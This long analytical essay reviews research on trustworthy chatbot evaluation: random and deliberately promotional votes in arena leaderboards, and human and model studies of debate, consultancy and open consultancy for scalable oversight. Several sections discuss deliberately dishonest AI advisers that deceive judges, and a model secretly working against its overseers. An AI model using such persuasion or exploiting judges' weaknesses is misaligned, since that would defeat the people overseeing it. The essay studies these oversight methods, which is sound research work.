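Platforms worry about careless votes because they can change rankings. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some of 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models with random ones. When they replaced 10%, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th place, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st.

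Evenly spread random votes should not favour one model over another, so these moves in opposite directions look mostly like chance. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles, and a small change in rating can move a model several places when many others have similar ratings. Rankings based on millions of votes should be less sensitive. Votes cast deliberately to promote a model are more dangerous, and each of the three models rose at least four places when 10% of the votes were cast this way in its favour.

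The simulation treats the existing votes as ground truth. If a fifth of them were already random, the original ranking was already imprecise, and the experiment measures only the effect of a further 10%. Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate the real share of careless votes.

Disagreement between voters is also a poor measure of carelessness. Four motivated computer science students with unlimited time agreed very little when they rated answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. A filter that removed people for disagreeing would have removed some of these careful judges.

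### When old models leave

Weak models can serve as anchors only while they stay in the pool. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the platform had almost stopped using 205 of its 243 public models in battles, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The platform also showed some companies' models far more than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka.

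Bradley–Terry ratings can compare two models that were never matched against each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. An old model that has been matched against models from both 2023 and 2025 provides such a link. The best-fitting ratings are finite only if, however the models are split into two groups, some model in each group has beaten one in the other. In a simulation of seven models, Singh and colleagues restricted which pairs could be matched until the chain broke, and four of the seven were misranked.

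Old votes also become less representative when people start asking different things. In a second simulation, four models were compared in 1,000 battles mostly on one kind of task, then 1,000 mostly on another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others, because its results from the old mix of tasks still counted. Something similar could happen on the real platform, where English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50% in under two years. The simulations show that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it has distorted the platform's.

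Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena. The platform, then called LMArena, disputed many of their claims, including those about how much companies gain from testing several versions privately and how small a share of battles open models receive. LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience. It did not contest the argument about broken links, and promised to mark retired models clearly.

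Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that the platform lists retired models publicly and normally gives each public model the same chance of appearing, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience. But the platform may retire a model because a newer version exists, even though being superseded is what makes a model useful as an anchor. Showing five or ten frozen models of varied strength at a low, constant rate would preserve the links between old and new models with little downside.

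### What would it take to plant a null system?

No public arena appears to have deliberately included a null system. There is none in Arena's changelog between August 2025 and October 2026, although the changelog covers only notable changes and might omit a quiet experiment. According to the changelog, Arena has occasionally paired a model with itself by accident, when it served the same model through two connections. Arena deletes those battles, but they would make a useful control. Both answers come from the same model, so any consistent preference for the left or right must come from the voters.

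The number of votes needed is modest. If 20% of votes are random, a null system should win about 10% of its decisive battles. About 3,500 decisive votes would be enough to estimate that win rate to within 1 percentage point, and therefore the lapse rate to within 2. Chen and colleagues found that 64% of votes on frozen pairs were decisive, which suggests planning for about 5,400 votes in total. Estimating the lapse rate separately for ten languages, with the same precision, would take ten times as many votes.

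In June, Arena (2026) reported a total of more than 82 million votes, up from the 2 million that Zhao and colleagues counted in October 2024. The increase averages roughly 125,000 votes a day across all its leaderboards. At that rate, using one battle in 1,000 would finish the test in about six weeks. At the August 2024 rate of about 5,800 battles a day, the test would have needed one battle in 100 for three months.

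The null system's replies should be fluent answers to unrelated prompts, in the user's language and of ordinary length. A fixed refusal would sometimes deserve to win, and gibberish might make people suspect a fault and abandon the battle. The null system should face strong models, so that voters rarely have reason to reject both replies. Each person should see it only once, because otherwise a few very active voters could decide the result. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes. To estimate the lapse rate for votes instead of voters, the platform would then have to weight each person's verdict by how often they vote.

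Arena could state in its policy that a small share of battles include a test system, without saying which battles. Arena already tells users that they may see unreleased models under codenames, so an unfamiliar name after the vote wouldn't surprise them, though labeling the system "quality check" would be more honest. These battles would still meet Arena's current rule that every battle include a publicly available model, because the test system's opponent would be publicly available.

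Each user shown the null system would still get one good answer, but not the second opinion they came for. This would affect more people than the 5,400 who vote, since many leave without voting. The platform should keep the null system away from medical questions and from anyone who seems distressed, because an irrelevant reply could harm them. It should also exclude these battles from the leaderboard, because each careless vote for the null system would count heavily against the strong model it beat. The platform should calculate the null system's win rate before and after filtering out anomalous voters, and the filter should not use these votes to identify them. The difference would show how much random voting the filter removes, which nobody can tell from the ranking alone.

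## How much better do people judge after a debate than after weaker help?

In four experiments published since 2023, people who followed a debate were 9 or 10 percentage points more accurate than people who heard from a single adviser. Debate's lead over no help varied much more, from about 7 to 28 points, and two earlier experiments found no benefit. Much of this variation comes from differences in the baselines, because "weaker help" has ranged from a searchable copy of the text to no help.

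### Short debates that added nothing

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a wrong one in at most 500 characters, plus up to three short quotations. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, during which they could search the story.

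Accuracy depended a little on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Workers who had only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time. Those who also had the quotations were right 72% to 74% of the time, and those who had both quotations and arguments, 68% to 72%. The quotations improved accuracy, and adding the arguments brought no further improvement. Without the condition that added only quotations, Parrish and colleagues might have credited the improvement to the arguments.

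Carelessness probably wasn't the main problem, since the typical worker got 88.9% of the easy control items right. These items made up about a tenth of the tasks, and some of them paired the wrong answer with an argument or quotations from a different question.

One possible explanation was that neither argument addressed the other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers added rebuttals. The 16 best of 32 hired judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They answered 72.2% of questions correctly after reading the arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% with only the story and quotations, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers, judges abstained more, and the error rates were almost equal (13.3%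 with arguments and 13.7% without).

Both experiments were hard tests for debate, because a judge who can search the story needs a debater less. They show that short arguments did not help judges beyond what quotations and a quick search did. They give little indication of how much debate would help a judge who cannot see the evidence at all, which is closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

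### An adviser without an opponent

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judges could not read the story. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the verified quotations the debaters chose to reveal. They could question both sides and decided when to end the debate.

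The team also introduced consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, as a baseline. The adviser had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the limit on text per round was the same in both settings. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by a member of the team, describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, in which a person rates a single model without hearing from a critic.

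Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The ten-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points. Prior knowledge cannot have contributed much, because in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believed it would score 50%. Judges scored 74%, so they could often tell good advice from bad, but consultants arguing for the wrong answer still deceived them 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has every reason to present that evidence. Judges read arguments and quotations in both settings, so comparing debate with consultancy isolates the effect of having an opponent.

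The result was different when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were then right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so poorly that judges were right more often when it was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%), which left an opponent little deception to expose.

The comparison was also not fully randomised. Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, and the mix of participants changed in between. Michael and colleagues partly corrected for this, but some of the ten points could still reflect differences between the people or questions.

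In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also used AI debaters but made them more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. These judges made 953 judgments in the test phase, again without seeing the stories.

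People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after consultancy. Khan and colleagues also measured how often people were right when they saw only the question and the two answers, which was 60%. This uninformed baseline reflects prior knowledge and good guesses, since some wrong answers presumably sound less likely than the right one even to someone who hasn't read the story. Assuming a baseline of 50% would overstate the benefit of debate by ten points.

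A single adviser with verified quotations accounted for 18 points of the 28-point gain from debate, even though the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Adding an opponent accounted for the other 10. There was little room for further improvement, since people who had read the stories without a time limit scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions, although Khan and colleagues expect such readers to do somewhat better on the subset used here.

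Judges who only read a finished debate were as accurate as those who took part by questioning the debaters. The benefit therefore seems to come from the exchange between the debaters, and reading a transcript takes a judge much less time than taking part.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges who already had views on the topic, unlike people answering questions about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed scientific claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o presented arguments with cited sources, and the judges could ask it questions.

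The judges gave a verdict before and after each session, and their first answers served as the unaided baseline. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The choice of baseline makes only a modest difference because the two conditions started less than two points apart. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points over the judges' first answers, which is about 8 points better than the change after consultancy. Final accuracy was about 10 points higher after debate than after consultancy.

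Debate's advantage over consultancy was concentrated among people with mainstream beliefs. Their final accuracy was 15 points higher after debate, mainly because consultancy with a single adviser lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0%. Sceptics improved with either kind of help. Their accuracy was 5 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but this difference was not statistically significant. Each judge took part in several sessions, so the 896 sessions provide less evidence than 896 independent ones would.

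In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten topics on which people were likely to have only weak opinions, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. A participant might have to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely gave up research on them as unviable. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Across the five experiments, 507 participants judged one question each.

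In the main debate experiment, 92 people chose an answer, read a three-round debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned a single adviser, and their accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

### One result, five comparisons

The 16-point gain over prior beliefs is weaker support for debate than it seems, because the debate group began almost 9 points below chance and ended less than 8 points above it. The consultancy group began 10 points higher than the debate group. The table gives debate's advantage under several comparisons, with rough intervals calculated from the published percentages.

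| What debate is compared with | Advantage (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same judges' first answers | 16.3 | 7 to 26 |
| Blind guessing | 7.6 | −2 to 18 |
| Final accuracy after consultancy | 8.9 | −6 to 24 |
| Change in accuracy after consultancy | 18.8 | 2 to 36 |
| Final accuracy after consultancy, if half of each group had begun with the right answer | 13.8 | 0 to 27 |

A reader could conclude from the same 172 people that debate had no clear benefit, if they looked only at final accuracy, or that it was worth nearly 19 points, if they looked only at changes in accuracy.

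The debate group's low starting accuracy of 41.3% inflates the change. If some people in the group guessed and were unlucky, their accuracy would tend to rise when they answered again, even if they had learned nothing. This is called regression towards the mean. Two other groups in the same study scored 52.0% and 50.5% on the same kind of questions before reading a debate, which suggests that 41.3% was partly bad luck. Those groups gained 11.0 and 3.8 points from the debate.

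A simple calculation shows how much the low start could matter. Suppose a share s of judges switch answers, whether or not they were right, and a share a began with the right answer. Accuracy then changes by

s(1 − 2a)

In the debate group, initial accuracy (a) was 0.413 and a quarter of the judges switched answers, so random switching would have raised accuracy by about 4 points. That leaves a gain of about 12 points attributable to the debate itself.

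Judges in the debate group were also more likely to switch if they began with the wrong answer. Of the 54 who began wrong, 19 switched (35%), compared with 4 of the 38 who began right (11%). Bad luck at the start cannot produce that difference, so the debate must have given judges some information about which answer was true. In the consultancy group, 41% of those who began wrong and 44% of those who began right switched, so the advice seems to have given them almost no such information.

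Combining the three groups that read a debate about the question they had just answered gives a steadier estimate. These 324 people improved from 48.5% to 58.6%, and the interval for the final figure, 53% to 64%, is entirely above chance. A gain of about 10 points is therefore more believable than one of 16. Another group read a debate on one question, then answered a different question on the same topic and scored 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance.

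Luck may not be the only reason for the unequal start. Before the specific question, participants chose between a true and a false general statement about a topic, such as whether people have ever built working supersonic aircraft. In the consultancy group, 60% chose the true statement, compared with 51% in the debate group. That difference accounts for only about two of the ten points. Most of the rest comes from people who chose the false statement. Among them, 37.5% of the consultancy group answered the specific question correctly, compared with 20% of the debate group.

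### What a randomised comparison would show

The cleanest test would assign people at random to debate or consultancy and compare their final accuracy. Either group could still start with low accuracy by chance, but the confidence interval would allow for that, and regression towards the mean would not favour one protocol over the other. Carro and colleagues assigned people at random to specific questions within a topic, but they appear to have run the protocols as separate surveys, so the people who signed up for each may have differed.

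Such a study would need to be much larger, with about 500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the true accuracies were 57.6% and 48.75%. Researchers could reduce that number by recording people's first answers and adjusting for them, as in the last row of the table. This would make the comparison more precise without treating the improvement over first answers as the result.

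A third group could answer the question twice, with a pause but no help in between. Its change in accuracy would show how much people improve by thinking again. Comparing judges' answers after a debate with their prior beliefs cannot separate that improvement from the effect of the debate. A fourth group could read the evidence without arguments, as in the QuALITY experiments of 2022. Comparing its accuracy with the debate group's would show whether the arguments are useful or whether judges only need the facts in them.

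### Debate protects right answers

Rahman and colleagues published enough figures to break down the switches in the same way as for Carro and colleagues' study. The results of the two studies are closely similar on where debate's advantage comes from.

| Study and kind of help | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
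| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

A single consultant corrected judges' mistakes at least as often as a debate did. But judges who began with the right answer were much more likely to abandon it after hearing from a consultant than after a debate. When a consultant argues against a correct answer, nobody else defends it. In the COVID-19 study, judges kept their correct answer in only 49% of the 140 sessions in which a consultant argued against it.

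Those judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 73% of sessions. They were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If people followed a consultant equally often in both cases, their accuracy would be 50%, regardless of what they knew beforehand. Consultancy can therefore be worse than no help for people who already know something, and part of debate's lead over consultancy may come from the consultant making judges less accurate.

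People find it hard to recognise a bad adviser from conversation alone. In experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. When participants weren't told the correct answers, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong adviser persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%.

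Feedback may help explain why consultancy did so much better in some debate experiments than in others. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every session, so the judges could learn how dishonest consultants behave. Carro and colleagues' participants each judged only once, so they couldn't learn this way. The studies also differed in their questions, advisers and whether judges received verified quotations, so feedback is only one possible reason.

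### Confidence after good and bad advice

A judge who is wrong but unsure does less damage than one who is wrong and certain. Michael and colleagues scored their judges accordingly:

log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gave the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Someone who stopped immediately and gave each answer 50% would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people. The deduction for extra rounds explains most of the shortfall in consultancy, but even without it the judges would have scored no better than someone who gave each answer 50%. They scored this low even though 74% of their verdicts were right, because confident mistakes lower the score heavily. A judge who gives the right answer a probability of 5% scores −4.3 before any deduction for rounds.

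Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so judges did worse after consultancy than if they had given that answer every time. Judges were overconfident after debates too, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

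In Carro and colleagues' consultancy group, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell slightly. In the debate group, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, although accuracy improved. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so these scores are not estimates of the probability of being right. If the study had measured only people's confidence after getting help, consultancy would have ranked above debate.

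Judges' confidence after a debate is still useful for deciding which judgments to keep. Khan and colleagues discarded judgments made with less than 75% confidence after reading a debate. This left 65% of the judgments, and 94% of those were right. With the same threshold, only 74% of the remaining judgments were right in Carro and colleagues' debate and deliberation experiments. Raising the threshold to 85% left little more than a quarter of the judgments, and 75% of those were right.

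## Is consultancy too weak a baseline for debate?

Debate has usually beaten consultancy with human judges, but those consultants were assigned the answer they defended. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that debate's lead may show only that judges do better hearing both sides than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), who used consultancy in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, accept that it is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

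The adviser's error rate matters a great deal. If judges are right with probability a when the adviser is right and with probability b when it is wrong, and the adviser is right a share q of the time, their accuracy is

qa + (1 − q)b

In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, judges were correct 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer (a), 37% when it argued for the wrong one (b), and 70% after a debate. If judges responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be correct 79% of the time, more often than after a debate. An adviser that was right about 70% of the time would give the same accuracy as debate.

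The format of consultancy is realistic enough. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. Picking the answer by coin toss is artificial, but Kenton and colleagues did it to simulate a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the feedback does not favor right answers over wrong ones.

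### Letting the adviser choose its answer

Fabien Roger (2024) proposed a stronger baseline in *Open consultancy*. Suppose a model knows more than its overseers and may secretly be working against them. In open consultancy, the model picks an answer and writes a justification, and a non-expert judge estimates the probability that the answer is right. Developers use that probability as the reward in training. After training, they no longer need the judge and take whichever answer the model picks. If true answers are easier to argue for, even a dishonest model gets more reward by choosing them.

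Roger illustrates this with a toy model in which every argument has a convincingness score. Scores for true answers are normally distributed around ε and scores for false answers around −ε, both with standard deviation σ. The noise is much larger than the difference between the two means, and the AI model cannot predict the noise. Let ε be 0.1 and σ be 1, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

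In a debate, the judge picks the more convincing argument. The true answer's score minus the false answer's has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the true answer wins with probability Φ(0.2/√2), or 56%. In ordinary consultancy, the judge sees only one score and does best by believing the consultant whenever it is positive, which is right with probability Φ(0.1), or 54%. An open consultant that maximizes expected reward argues for the truth every time, because arguments for the true answer score 0.1 on average and arguments for the false one score −0.1.

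The open consultant does so well because the judge's noise averages out over many training examples. With 270 ratings of true answers and 270 of false ones, the true answers would have the higher average 99% of the time. The same averaging is dangerous if the judge leans slightly towards false answers, as the right-hand column shows.

| Protocol | Accuracy if true answers are slightly more convincing | Accuracy if false answers are slightly more convincing |
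|---|---|---|
| Debate | 56% | 44% |
| Ordinary consultancy | 54% | 46% |
| Open consultancy | 100% | 0% |

Roger acknowledges the exception but replies that anyone who knows that judges have no useful signal on a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. That is sound advice if overseers can identify such questions, which is difficult when they don't know the answers.

Open consultancy also has an advantage that does not depend on noise. An open consultant can work through a long calculation before choosing an answer. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to do this, because half the time the calculation would support its opponent. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy with a properly trained consultant would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on the QuALITY story questions, and a 50% probability that it would do so on GPQA, a set of very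 difficult science questions.

### Replies from debate researchers

In a comment on the post, a researcher from one of the teams that had used ordinary consultancy defended the even split. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always defers to it will also be right 90% of the time, which leaves little room for either protocol to improve on deference. The researchers wanted to measure how much judges learn from the protocol, and that is easiest when both protocols start from even odds. Otherwise the accuracies have to be corrected for different starting points. The commenter also expected that it would be hard to keep judges attentive once a model was reliable enough for them to stop checking.

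According to the same comment, open consultancy should be compared with an equally open debate. In Roger's comparison, only the consultant can choose which answer to defend. A model trained to win debates could also reason first, then choose the answer it expected to defend most successfully and argue for it against the next most promising one.

Akbir Khan, who led the study of persuasive AI debaters described in the previous section, objected to the assumption in Roger's toy model that an argument is as convincing alone as it is beside the opposing argument. His counterexample is the question of whether the square root of 3 is rational. It is irrational, but a capable adviser could write a plausible argument for either answer, and a non-expert who saw only one argument might well accept it. In a debate, the judge has to choose between the two, and each side can point out the other's mistakes.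 If false arguments are as convincing as true ones when nobody rebuts them, the reward gives an open consultant no reason to be honest.

Roger agreed that debate would probably work better than open consultancy for very capable AIs, because the interaction between arguments often matters. But Roger considered it an empirical question when this advantage begins and on which tasks. Roger also accepted ordinary consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers who are trying to make debate work and need to find its faults. Researchers asking how best to use an untrusted expert should still compare debate with the best alternative.

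Khan's objection and the even-odds argument are both strong, but they support different experiments. Even odds make it easier to see what an opponent contributes, but they don't show whether a developer should pay for a debate when one adviser, free to choose its answer, might do as well.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure altogether. Their first example is a protocol in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In a quick test on school-level maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time. The protocol would therefore score above 90% without providing any supervision, and would probably beat any protocol with a weak judge.

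Comparing debate with an unaided judge creates a different problem, called the weak baseline problem. When debaters can quote a story that the judge has not seen, the unaided judge has less information than the judge of a debate, so any gain from debate may come from the quotations alone. Researchers turned to consultancy partly to avoid this, since a consultant can also reveal quotations. But a coin toss decides whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer, which weakens consultancy as a baseline.

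Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the judge's belief in the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p(false) is the judge's belief in the false answer after the AI argues for it. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. If a judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying adviser with probability 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 with natural logarithms.

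The judge in this example always sides with the adviser and so is only 50% accurate under ordinary consultancy. Yet the adviser gets a higher reward for telling the truth, so training on the judge's beliefs would push it towards honesty. Roger's open consultant depends on this kind of advantage. The protocol that always believes the AI scores zero, because both probabilities are 1 and lying is rewarded as much as honesty.

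In a debate where both sides speak simultaneously and are equally skilled, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater the researchers are scoring. So if the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to the true answer, the false one gets 0.2, and the agent score difference is about 1.39. In such debates, the measure adds no information to the judge's own score. It is useful because researchers can also calculate it for consultancy without deciding how often the consultant lies.

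The measure gives the same score, 0.29, for beliefs of 0.08 and 0.06 as for beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6, although in the first case the judge rejects both advisers. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of unequal information, because quotations revealed in a debate can raise the score even if the arguments don't help the judge. Finally, it depends on researchers being able to make current models argue for false answers as a dishonest model would.

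Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 of the maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as advisers. They used a version based on the Brier score, which by their formula equals twice the gap between p(true) and p(false). The last column is calculated from that formula.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Gap between the two beliefs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
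| Debate, four variants | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | 62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 |
| Consultancy, four variants | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 |

On these problems, the judge did far worse with consultancy than with no help, so debate was almost guaranteed to beat consultancy. Debate's lead over the unaided judge was much smaller, and with 100 questions and one judge model, it is suggestive at best.

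Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that consultancy scored low because questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, since a single argument without questions did about as well as no help. But the consultants also had a different prompt, which told them that their arguments did not have to be correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The single arguments used the debaters' prompt, which mentioned an opponent and put more weight on finding a plausible interpretation. Some of the difference between consultancy and single arguments may come from these instructions.

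### Does debate beat no help when models judge?

Kenton and colleagues compared the protocols on a much larger scale. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets and made about five million calls to language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B. They ran consultancy twice on each question, once for each answer, and also had the judges answer without help.

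Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every kind of task, but its results against direct answering were less impressive. On questions about an article that only the advisers could see, debate helped every judge except Gemma. Judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. These results suggest that judges got some, but not all, of the missing information through debate.

On questions about mathematics, programming, logic and general knowledge, where judges and advisers had the same information, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than alone. The improvement for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant. Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate, Gemma perhaps because it could not follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Reporting only the comparison with consultancy would have made debate look useful for all four judges.

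Kenton and colleagues also examined open consultancy and introduced open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given itself and its opponent defends the other. They selected existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched the model's own, rather than running new ones. The model's own answer was right for 88% of the article questions, 84% of the questions without an article and 71% of those with images.

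Judges usually agreed with an open consultant, whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they accepted somewhat fewer right answers but caught far more wrong ones. On the article questions, open consultancy nevertheless gave the higher overall accuracy. An invented example shows how that can happen when the model is right 88% of the time:

| Protocol | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy if the model is right 88% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
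|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 95% | 20% | 86% | 58% |
| Open debate | 85% | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| Always accept | 100% | 0% | 88% | 50% |

In this example, debate catches three times as many mistakes but still has the lowest overall accuracy when the model is usually right. A researcher who compared only overall accuracy would therefore prefer no supervision. For training, the mistakes that judges approve can matter more, because the model earns a reward for them. Studies of open consultancy should therefore report judges' accuracy separately for right and wrong answers.

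This did not test Roger's proposal, because the judge's verdict counted as the final answer, whereas Roger would use the consultant's choice, and nobody had trained the consultants to convince the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained both debaters and consultants on a reading task. Model judges answered more accurately when they judged debaters trained to win, but the researchers found no such relationship for consultants trained to persuade without an opponent. The result supports Khan's view that skill at persuasion is more useful to the judge when an opponent can reply, but it does not show which answer a consultant would learn to choose.

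### A critic instead of an opponent

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy as its main baseline. A "proposer" model solves a problem and defends its solution. Debate adds a "critic" that can agree or disagree, so neither model has to argue for an answer it rejects. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The tasks are 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge can see the whole problem.

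They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. If 65% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts every solution gets 65% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 39%. Macro-F1 therefore removes most of the reward for blind deference without forcing the adviser to be wrong half the time.

The last two columns of the table show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what others had said.

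| Proposer and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

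The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. In the three successful pairings, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and judges checked less after hearing from it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge treats the criticism as a claim to verify. The data cannot show whether either condition would be enough alone, because there are only five pairings and the two conditions failed together.

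Consultancy can also be a weak baseline because of the judge's prompt. When the researchers gave the first pair's judge a simpler prompt, its score in consultancy rose and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Researchers spend more effort on the method they are developing, so a baseline can be weak because nobody tried to improve it.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with or without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. The judges' scores also ended up within 3 points of the critic's. Always accepting the critic's verdict would therefore have worked about as well as using the judge, and is a natural baseline for this design. The experiment is good evidence that a weak judge can use a capable critic's help, but not that the judge improves on the critic.

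### What model judges can tell us about people

Model judges cost little enough that researchers can test dozens of variations, and some of the results apply to any judge. For instance, the effect of the adviser's error rate on accuracy follows from arithmetic. If a model judge accepts nearly every wrong answer under a protocol, that is also a reason to doubt the protocol before trying it on people.

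Weaker models are a poor guide to how much people would gain from debate when judging. People generally did better after debate than after consultancy, but Carro and colleagues found no such advantage when weaker models judged. In one experiment, the model judges' accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after consultancy and from 85% to 79% after debate, although the fall after debate was not statistically significant.

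Models also changed their answers differently from people. Model judges that began mostly wrong went from 13% to 8% after a debate, while people corrected about a third of their wrong first answers. After consultancy, models that began mostly wrong rose from 11% to 21%, and those that began mostly right fell from 92% to 75%. A single adviser could therefore talk both models and people out of a right answer, but only people were good at using a debate to correct themselves.

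Training may explain part of the difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers tune models to answer questions directly, which would strengthen the unaided baseline and leave the models with little practice at judging debates. Asking their model judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict generally made no difference or lowered accuracy. A model may also have learned the answers to public test questions during training. Human judges have other problems, such as fatigue and loyalty to a view, that a model judge will not reproduce reliably.

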